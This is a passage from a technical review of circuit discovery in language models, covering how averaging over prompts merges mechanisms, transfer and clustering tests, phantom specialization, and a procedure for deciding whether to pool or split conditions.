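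This also helps in choosing what to try next. Levins's main example concerned how species adapt to uncertain environments. Two of his models for it ignored genetics, so he added one with explicit genes to see whether the result still held. After four schemes that all damage the same copy of a protein segment, a fifth way of damaging it would add little. Reversing the direction of patching, or replacing the gradient estimates with exact patches, would test an assumption that the first four share.

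## Finding and separating mechanisms that an average has merged

Unions and intersections combine circuits found separately under each corruption scheme. But even a single scheme's circuit may merge several mechanisms, because discovery methods average each edge's effect over every prompt in the dataset. If the model uses one mechanism for some prompts and another for the rest, the circuit can include edges from both, and the list of edges doesn't show which edges matter for which prompts.

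### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using IOI and three other tasks. In entity binding, the model looks up an object by its container, as in "The coin is in box A, the map is in box B. Box A contains the". In arithmetic, it completes sums such as "10 + 50 =". In sequence completion, it continues a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt.

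For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on a half-and-half mixture of the same total size. They kept the top 5% of edges each time and measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, arithmetic and entity binding gave these results:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
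|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A score of −0.17 means the arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than a model with every component replaced. Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

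The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. Exact patching, which they could run only for IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small, gave the same pattern.

Plain EAP reproduced it in seven of nine cases. In one of the two exceptions, the single-task circuits already partly worked on each other's prompts, so there was little to merge. The other exception combined arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Averaging over a mixture can therefore also lose one of the mechanisms, even when each task makes up half the data.

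Rai and colleagues then checked where the mixed circuits' edges came from. In the EAP-IG circuit for arithmetic and entity binding, 28% of the edges appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Across all tasks, models, methods and mixing proportions, 88–99% of edges appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. They take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combines parts of two mechanisms rather than representing a third that serves both tasks.

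However, averaging makes a high percentage almost inevitable. In a half-and-half mixture, an edge's expected score is the mean of its expected scores on the two tasks, so its absolute value can't exceed the larger of the two tasks' absolute values. If the averages were exact and all three circuits used the same cut-off, every edge in the mixed circuit would also be in at least one single-task circuit. New edges can appear mainly because keeping the top 5% of edges sets a different cut-off for each dataset. The failure of the single-task circuits on each other's prompts is better evidence of two mechanisms.

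The size of the circuits probably helps to hide the mixture. Mixing halves the score of an edge that matters for only one task, but 5% of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 1,600, which leaves room for both tasks' important edges. Faithfulness also doesn't penalise extra edges. In Llama, more than half of the mixed circuit's edges were not in the arithmetic circuit, but the mixed circuit still scored 0.92 on arithmetic.

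### Variants of a single task

Even a dataset for a single task can contain prompts that the model handles differently. To look for such cases, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some IOI prompts had three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. The entity-binding prompts varied the length of the list and the position of the item in question, and some arithmetic prompts had the sum written out in words. The researchers compared variants only when they differed in a single respect.

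For variants i and j, with circuits $C_i$ and $C_j$ and test prompts $D_j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

This compares circuit i with variant j's own circuit on the same prompts. Transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor, which Rai and colleagues estimated by resampling the test prompts in pairs and taking the 95th percentile of the differences in a circuit's faithfulness. The median floor was 0.056. They excluded one pair because its scores were too unstable to test, which left 136:

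| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The pairs also share circuits, so they aren't 136 independent tests.

### Reading one-way transfer

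Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows one-way transfer on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes. The circuit for questions about the last object scores 0.93 on its own prompts and 1.22 on questions about the first object. The circuit for questions about the first object scores 0.80 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the last object.

The most natural reading is that the mechanism for the last object includes what the model needs for the first, plus something more. Rai and colleagues also allow for two mechanisms that partly overlap. We can't tell from transfer scores alone which reading is right, and the test can also produce one-way transfer for other reasons.

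Circuits transfer easily to a variant whose own circuit is poor. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. The circuits for the six other list lengths all score higher on those prompts, but the three-object circuit falls far short on the prompts for every other length. This weak circuit therefore accounts for six of the 86 one-way pairs. It seems more likely that EAP-IG did badly on the three-object prompts than that lists of three need a smaller mechanism than lists of two.

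A transfer can also count as a failure when the shortfall is negligible. The arithmetic circuits never fell short by more than about 0.03, but two pairs count as one-way because the noise floors for arithmetic are between 0.013 and 0.031. The floors also account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. A second circuit for the same variant, found on new prompts, might fall short of the first by more than the floor, which could explain some of the one-way pairs.

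A one-way result is most convincing when both circuits do well on their own prompts and the shortfall is large. The two name orders in IOI meet this standard when Rai and colleagues use exact patching on GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA (recipient named first) | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA (giver named first) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.57 | 0.95 |

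The BABA circuit works for both orders, but the pooled circuit does badly on ABBA prompts, even though the data it came from included them. Its score of 0.94 on the pooled test set hides this failure. That score is so close to its BABA score that ABBA prompts must carry little weight in the pooled set, although Rai and colleagues describe the set as a combination of the two orders.

### Pairs that transfer in neither direction

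Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one for each model, compare names with letter labels in IOI. A fourth compares IOI prompts that include three people with prompts that have an extra sentence in the middle. The other three involve questions about the last object in a list of eight.

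Some of these failures are much clearer than others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names falls short by 0.27 on letter labels, and the circuit for letter labels falls short by 0.13 on names. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for the eighth object falls short by 0.059 on questions about the fourth, barely above the noise floor of 0.053.

Circuit overlap also separates these seven pairs from the others, but it barely distinguishes one-way pairs from pairs that transferred both ways. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's data had an index of 0.58, so an index of 0.55 between two variants is close to what sampling noise alone would produce.

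### Circuits that depend on the template

Finding a separate circuit for each prompt can reveal groups of prompts that nobody specified in advance. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues used CEAP to do this for 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups, each corresponding to particular templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits on IOI and in Pythia-160M.

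They also ran one prompt with another prompt's circuit. For a prompt that begins "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small gives verbs of the right number 0.12 more probability than verbs of the wrong number. The prompt's own circuit reduces this difference to 0.07. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" instead gives the wrong verbs 0.22 more probability than the right ones.

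These two prompts differ in their contrasts as well as their wording. The counterfactual version of the first changes "parent", the last word before the verb, while that of the second changes "senators", so attention heads have to carry its number forward from the start of the sentence. The other templates in the dataset differ in the same way, which may explain part of the split into two groups. If so, a researcher who pools these templates also pools two kinds of contrast, even though they all share the corruption scheme "change the number of a noun".

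This explanation can't apply to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), because its method, ACC++, uses no counterfactual inputs. ACC++ starts from an attention head that attends strongly to some token and looks for the signals from earlier components that cause this attention. A signal is what a component writes along one of the directions that the head uses to match tokens. ACC++ removes the most important signals from the calculation until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

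Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits for 3,000 prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings, using only prompts that the model got right. They grouped the circuits by the Jaccard index of their signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order (ABBA or BABA), with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by name order, but without a sharp boundary. A split that matters in one model is therefore a poor guide to dividing the data for another.

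Franco and colleagues could separate the groups more easily by comparing signals than by comparing lists of heads. One reason is that the same head can receive different information in each group. Head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, appears in the typical circuit for each name order. But the signals that reach it at the token "to", where it looks for a name to copy, point in partly opposite directions in the two circuits (their cosine similarity is negative).

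Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe these signals in words. In the BABA circuit, several earlier heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. In the ABBA circuit, where the recipient comes first, head 9.9 uses more general cues about parallel structure. The descriptions come from one representative prompt per group and are only suggestive. But intersecting the two circuits at the level of heads would keep head 9.9 without showing that its input differs between them.

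A similar pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI prompts in several languages. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language within each order. The model used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but partly different signals.

### Why paraphrases may seem harmless

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits changed little when they paraphrased the prompts (a mean Jaccard index of 0.80), which seems to conflict with the finding that circuits depend on the template. The results may differ because each of their datasets already mixed several templates, which Wu and colleagues describe as the usual practice. If the original and paraphrased datasets contain similar mixtures, averaging will merge the same mechanisms in both and produce similar circuits.

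This explanation is an inference, not a result from either paper. It fits Franco and colleagues' finding that the order of the names separates the circuits in GPT-2 small, since rewording a prompt often leaves that order unchanged. To test it, a researcher could find one circuit using prompts from a single template, then another using prompts from a different template. If the explanation is right, those two circuits should differ more than circuits from two mixed datasets. If they don't, the stability under paraphrase reflects something the templates share.

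### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, and leaving the rest of circuit discovery unchanged. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG, and store the scores without averaging them.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Mark these edges 1 and all others 0.
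3. Reduce each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Divide the prompts into K groups with k-means, which places each prompt in the group with the nearest centre.
5. Run the usual discovery method separately on each group.
6. Test every circuit on new prompts of each kind. Then repeat the discovery and testing with random groups of the same sizes.

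The random groups are essential because circuits from any two halves of a dataset will differ somewhat. Only a difference that random groups don't produce suggests that the clusters have separated distinct mechanisms.

Step 2 discards the signs of the effects. An edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts equally on the rest, like component D in the invented example, would have the same absolute score on every prompt, so it couldn't help separate the two halves. Clustering would find the halves only if other edges also differed between them. Rai and colleagues report similar results without step 2, so a researcher who suspects effects with opposite signs can reasonably skip it.

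### Where grouping worked and where it didn't

In mixtures of two to four tasks, the method produced clusters that each contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the sequence-completion clusters had high faithfulness on sequence completion and near-zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups, which mixed the tasks, worked on both.

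The results were weaker within a task. Rai and colleagues first looked at the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of the seven pairs, the cluster circuits formed a clear two-block pattern, with different circuits explaining different variants. A fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided version. But random groups also produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs, so the evidence for an advantage over random grouping comes from very few cases.

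For the other 129 pairs, the clusters did not consistently show more structure than random groups. The method may be missing subtle differences, or many of these pairs may contain no difference in mechanism, particularly where one-way transfer came from a weak circuit. Qwen2.5's results for punctuation support the second explanation in one case. The circuit for lists with commas transferred to lists with full stops, but the full-stop circuit did not transfer to lists with commas and scored only 0.45 on its own prompts. Each cluster contained equal numbers of both kinds of list.

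A clean split can also be misleading. In Llama, 199 of 200 prompts with the simplest kind of repeated sequence formed their own cluster, yet all the sequence-completion circuits transferred in both directions. The clusters reflected a difference in edge scores that had little effect on how well the circuits worked. The faithfulness test in step 6 is therefore more important than the purity of the clusters, though even a difference that affects transfer may not mean that the model computes the answer differently.

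Agreement between unrelated methods is more reassuring. In GPT-2 small, the clusters that Rai and colleagues found split the IOI prompts roughly by name order, and so did those that Franco and colleagues found, even though one study estimated the effects of patching and the other traced attention within a single run.

### Choosing the number of groups

Rai and colleagues chose K for the task mixtures with the gap statistic, a standard method that compares the data with random points spread evenly over the same range. If $W_K$ measures how widely the prompts scatter within K clusters, the gap is

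$$\text{Gap}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[\log W_K] - \log W_K.$$

A large gap means the clusters are much tighter than clusters in structureless data. The rule picks the smallest K for which adding one more cluster doesn't increase the gap by more than a margin for sampling error.

This gave 7 clusters each in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5, and 11 in Llama. The number depended on the clustering algorithm as well as the data. For the same mixture in GPT-2 small, four combinations of clustering algorithm and dimension reduction method gave 6, 7, 7 and 12 clusters. On smaller datasets with only two or three variants of one task, the rule typically chose 10 clusters, which split each variant across several of them.

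For those datasets, Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the number of variants they had written. They acknowledge that these results show what the method can recover if someone already knows the right K. That is a significant limitation because a researcher with an ordinary dataset doesn't know how many mechanisms it contains.

Their search also started at K = 2, so a single mechanism was never a possible result. Faithfulness doesn't establish the number of mechanisms either, because if we score each prompt by the most faithful of K circuits, a larger K gives more chances of a good score, even when the groups are random.

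Clustering prompts by their measured effects can also produce groups from pure noise, and comparing the clusters with random groups doesn't control for this. A stricter control would run the same clustering on prompts from a single variant. If the resulting circuits differ as much as those from the mixed dataset, the clusters aren't evidence of separate mechanisms.

Clustering is therefore most useful for suggesting divisions that nobody had thought of. A researcher can then describe each division in words, write new prompts on both sides of it, and check whether the two circuits still fail to transfer. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to a cluster and what to do with clusters that have no obvious description, and this procedure helps with both.

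### Rare mechanisms

Averaging dilutes the effects of a mechanism that few prompts use, as with component E in the invented example. An edge with an effect of s on a share p of the prompts and none on the rest enters the circuit only if

$$p \geq \frac{t}{s},$$

where t is the cut-off. With an effect of 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.5, E would need to matter on at least 56% of inputs instead of 5%.

Rai and colleagues mixed IOI prompts with sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the circuit from the mixture was 88% as faithful as a dedicated IOI circuit. At 40%, it matched the dedicated circuit. They warn that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that a small subset of examples uses.

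Clustering can miss rare mechanisms too. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, and an edge marked 1 on a share p of the prompts has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if p is 50% but only 0.0475 if p is 5%. A small group can still stand out if many edges change together, but 5% of 600 prompts is only 30, which may be too few for a stable circuit. A researcher who suspects that certain prompts trigger a rare mechanism will get better results by writing several hundred of them and analysing them separately.

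### Whether a whole task has a circuit

Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because circuits vary with the template and no dataset can include every template that expresses the task. They also argue that changing a known circuit may not have the intended effect on unfamiliar templates.

They see this as a shortcoming of current models. In their view, if a person can solve every version of a task with one procedure, a single circuit should be able to do the same, so a model that uses several circuits has learned redundant algorithms. They tested whether training models with mostly zero weights would merge the circuits, and found little evidence that it did. On a Python task about choosing the matching quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the most comparable dense one. Making the sparse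 models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks.

Many templates can share a circuit, which weakens the argument from countless templates. Wu and colleagues' own agreement prompts came in many templates but fell into only two groups. In 129 of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, at least one of the two circuits passed the transfer test on the other variant. A circuit that covers most of the common ways to express a task therefore seems possible, though nobody can guarantee it will work on an untested template.

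A circuit can cover many prompts while containing several mechanisms. The mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding covers two unrelated tasks, and the full model covers every task it can do. Rai and colleagues therefore recommend looking for a circuit for each mechanism and defining its scope as the prompts that use it. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Both proposals depend on the researcher's choices, because the discovery method, the contrast and the cut-off affect which prompts appear to share a circuit.

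## Telling a different circuit from a different mechanism

Researchers who split a dataset and treat every new circuit as a new mechanism may count one mechanism several times, because circuit discovery often returns different edges when repeated on the same kind of prompt. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized for different inputs but tests of what they compute show no matching difference.

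### Copying rare and common words

Their main experiment used a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and it should predict the target. The counterfactual input replaces the second set of five with other random words, so the model has no earlier match to copy from. Makou and colleagues drew all the words in each prompt from one of four frequency bands, so that the words were about equally common in the training data. In a fifth condition, the control, they sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

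| Model | Mean Jaccard index within a condition | Mean Jaccard index between conditions | Accuracy kept by edges shared by all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In every model, circuits from different conditions overlap slightly less than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same condition. The difference is statistically reliable but never exceeds 0.032. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlap by about 0.37, while repeated extractions within a band overlap by only 0.39. A researcher who extracted just one circuit per band would see only the first figure and might conclude that the bands use different mechanisms.

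Makou and colleagues calculate transfer efficiency by starting with the edges that all five conditions share, adding edges from one condition's circuit, and measuring how much accuracy rises on each condition. They divide the average rise on the other four conditions by the rise on the condition the edges came from. In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

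Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. However, adding these edges closes the whole gap between the shared edges and the complete circuit in every model, and they report elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added set therefore seems to include all of the circuit's edges except the shared ones. If so, transfer efficiency measures how well whole circuits transfer, which a researcher still needs to know before splitting the bands.

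Edges that really are confined to one condition seem to be mostly noise. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of three extractions, whereas 57–82% of the edges shared by all conditions appeared in all three.

The last row of the table also shows that a strict intersection can perform badly. In the 1.4B model, the edges shared by all five conditions keep only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Edges shared by at least three conditions close at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in all four models above 70M. The strict intersection probably does worse because ACDC keeps different members of a group of interchangeable edges in different runs, so none of them is shared by all five conditions.

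A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the circuits' accuracy.

### What the averages leave open

Circuits transferred less well from common words to rare words than the other way around. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on prompts with common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on prompts with rare words. Rare-word prompts are harder, so a fairer baseline is the 82.9% that the rarer bands' circuits averaged on their own prompts. The common-word circuits fell about 11 points short of that baseline. The equivalent shortfall was 4 to 9 points in the 160M, 410M and 1B models.

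Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since rare-word circuits contain more edges (about a fifth more in the 1.4B model). The agreement task supports this explanation, because its rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges would test the explanation directly.

Averaged over all conditions, circuits did better on their own condition by only 0.016–0.029 accuracy points. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013–0.026 points, depending on the model, or about three to six of the 225 test prompts. This sensitivity estimate is approximate because the calculation treats 15 comparisons as independent, although they share circuits and datasets. The test would probably miss a mechanism that affected only one or two prompts.

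Makou and colleagues suspect that resampling ablation created the small advantage, because the advantage vanished when they set the activations outside the circuit to zero. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduced the benefit of the added edges to less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5–7 points, larger than under resampling, though not statistically significant. So there may still be a small real difference between the bands.

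Mahale also objects that if discovery merely picked one of several interchangeable circuits, the circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. For IOI, pairs of circuits had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given the circuits' accuracies and 1 is perfect agreement. But Makou and colleagues also found a kappa near zero between circuits from the same band, so unrelated errors don't indicate that separate bands have separate mechanisms. They do show that circuits with equal accuracy may not be interchangeable on individual prompts.

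### Swapping internal states

Makou and colleagues also tested the full model, without relying on any circuit. They ran it on a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. If both bands represent the answer the same way, the model should give the second prompt's target word. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps within a band and swaps between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

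These rates come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last or third-last layer in every model. By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed even if the model had used two different mechanisms to compute it. A more demanding test would swap an intermediate result, such as the signal that determines which earlier word induction heads attend to.

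The timing of the computation does depend on word frequency. Makou and colleagues decoded a prediction from each layer and found that it reached its final form 78–90% of the way through the network for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common ones. Rare and common words can share a mechanism even if their predictions settle at different depths.

### A control with two known mechanisms

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little unless the same tests can detect them when they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the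 MLP blocks there did the reverse, so the two rules used different components.

The discovery pipeline separated the rules in all six models:

| Measure | Frequency bands, 1.4B model | Two rules, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index within a condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Jaccard index between conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Transfer between repeated extractions | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Transfer efficiency between conditions | 97% | −6% |

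Transfer between repeated extractions is a circuit's accuracy on another dataset from the same condition, divided by its accuracy on its own dataset. A circuit for one rule gave the right answer for the other rule only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms with almost completely separate components, but not whether the tests would detect mechanisms in a pretrained language model that share most of their components.

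The tests also miss finer differences. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still have the same circuit. When Makou and colleagues scored edges separately by position, the bands differed slightly more than repeated extractions did. They did not examine features, the more specific signals inside a component. Franco and colleagues found that one IOI head receives different signals for different name orders, so bands with the same circuit could still differ in their features.

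### Selected edges or whole components

The result also depends on how researchers run a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps the clean activation on that connection and uses counterfactual values on the other 49. Source-level evaluation keeps the clean activation on all 50, because the head belongs to the circuit.

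In the 1.4B model, the edges shared by all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. Across the five models, this difference ranged from 22 points to 85 points, with the 1.4B model's the largest. The selected edges touched many components, so source-level evaluation restored a large part of the network that ACDC had removed.

This can hide both kinds of mistake. It makes the strict intersection look sufficient, so a researcher won't notice that the circuits complete it with different edges. It also makes transfer too easy, because two circuits that connect the same heads in different ways count as identical.

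The 85 points apply to the strict intersection, not to a typical circuit. The complete circuits in the 1.4B model already averaged 88% accuracy at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

Edge-level faithfulness scores aren't always lower than node-level ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave the hand-built IOI circuit substantially higher faithfulness, with one version well above 100%. Edge-level evaluation is still preferable because it tests the circuit that the researcher reports.

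### Many circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately looks for alternative circuits. Its method learns which edges to keep and sets all others to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches for another, penalising every edge reused from the first. Both searches favour circuits that perform the task, contain few edges and leave the rest of the model with little ability to do the task.

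For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46. Across the other benchmark tasks, the index ranged from 0.05 to 0.11.

The paper concludes that a task has no unique circuit, and the two IOI circuits support this. Its argument that there is no common core is less convincing. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges in their union, but twenty random sets of edges would almost certainly share none. The 11 shared edges alone also gave the right name on more than 90% of prompts.

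An even smaller subgraph of three edges, running from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, reached 86.7%. Wang and colleagues had identified head 10.7 as one that lowers the correct name's score. With its other inputs set to zero, the head probably can't attend selectively, so it may suppress every name and the repeated one most. That would leave the right name ahead, but the full model doesn't solve the task this way. A circuit that succeeds in isolation may therefore show what its parts can do rather than what they do in the full model.

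The paper also argues that these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two reduced it to about 32% or less. The search failed to find a good circuit for IOI as a whole without the three edges, but it succeeded for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. This could mean that pooling the name orders created a false core. Each separate circuit could also have succeeded by using position alone, because the right name always comes first in ABBA prompts and second in BABA prompts.

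Stricter criteria reduce the number of possible circuits. When EdgePruning's IOI circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, not just choose the right name, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 0.06 to 0.34. But circuits still depend on arbitrary choices. ACDC found substantially different circuits when it visited the heads in each layer in a different order, even though that order has no bearing on how the model works.

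Redundancy also appears among individual neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each of a set of two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets. Patching all 12 made three small language models prefer the answer to the first step on 28 questions. For 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

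### High overlap without a shared mechanism

If low overlap doesn't prove that mechanisms differ, high overlap doesn't prove that they are the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks in five models, including IOI, addition and science questions. It asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across prompts, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. These are the EAP-IG results for circuits made of whole components and of individual MLP neurons:

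| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half the prompts | Extra damage to the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The extra damage is the drop in a task's accuracy when the researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove another task's circuit. For whole components, the extra damage is negligible. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, which may do general processing that every task needs.

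The discovery method affected overlap more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different attribution signal. A researcher comparing conditions should therefore use one method throughout and include an unrelated task as a baseline for how much overlap that method produces even when the tasks differ.

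Transfer can be misleading for a similar reason. Yavuz also chose 12 neurons that mattered for questions about capital cities in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, not information about any particular city. The effect of zeroing them transferred well, but it didn't show how the model found the answer.

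### A decision procedure

To decide whether two conditions need separate circuits, a researcher can work through the following steps, keeping the discovery method and selection rule fixed:

1. **Repeat the extraction.** Run discovery at least three times per condition on fresh prompts. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. **Compare overlap within and between conditions.** Add circuits for an unrelated task as a reference. If overlap between conditions is lower than within them, check that a difference in circuit size isn't responsible.
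3. **Test transfer in both directions at edge level.** On each condition's prompts, compare the other condition's circuits with its own. Use the differences between repeated extractions as the noise floor, and report each direction separately.
4. **Swap internal states.** Exchange an intermediate result between conditions, in a layer before the answer is complete. Compare the success rate with swaps inside one condition.
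5. **Run a positive control.** Apply the same pipeline to two mechanisms known to differ, and estimate the smallest difference it could detect.

The results can then guide the choice:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Circuits transfer both ways and swaps succeed, whether or not their edges differ | Pool the conditions and keep the edges that recur in most runs |
| Each circuit works on its own condition but fails on the other, and swaps fail | Split the conditions |
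| Circuits transfer in one direction only | Repeat with equal circuit sizes, and report the conditions separately if the shortfall remains |
| Circuits transfer but swaps fail | Look for differences in token positions or in the signals that shared components carry |
| Circuits fail to transfer but swaps succeed | Check circuit quality and swap at an earlier layer before deciding |
| The positive control fails | Draw no conclusion from the failure to find a difference |

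The procedure supports pooling the frequency bands in most respects, though the shortfall on rare words still needs explaining. It supports splitting the two trained rules. The seven pairs of prompt variants for which Rai and colleagues found no transfer in either direction fall in between, because some of those failures barely exceeded the noise floor.

Each condition should also contain only one kind of prompt, as far as the researcher can tell. If both conditions mix the same two mechanisms, their circuits may include both mechanisms and transfer perfectly between conditions. The procedure would then support pooling the conditions without revealing that each one mixes two mechanisms.

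Circuits found under different corruption schemes can fail to transfer even if they belong to the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but always corrupted the repeated words in the same way, so their results support pooling across vocabulary, not across corruption schemes. In the invented IOI example, scheme 1 gives the circuit {A, C} and scheme 2 gives {B, C}. Leaving out A alone lowers the logit difference by 0.8 under scheme 1, and leaving out B does the same under scheme 2, so neither circuit transfers to the other scheme. Yet A and B may be two inputs to a single mechanism that ends in C. The failure to transfer is a good reason to report the schemes separately, but a researcher would also need evidence that the model can use one mechanism without the other before counting two.

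## Checking a pooled circuit on individual and worst-case inputs

Researchers usually report one average faithfulness score for a pooled circuit. That score can be close to 1 even if the circuit fails badly on some inputs, because overshoots on some inputs can offset shortfalls on others, much as errors cancel in causal scrubbing, and failures on a small share of inputs have little effect on the average. Suppose the full model has the same logit difference on every prompt, and a circuit matches it exactly on 98% of prompts but gives its negative on the other 2%. The circuit's average faithfulness is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

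Finding such failures requires a score for each input. The usual ratio is a poor choice because it can be enormous even when the circuit is only slightly off.

### The faithfulness ratio on single pairs

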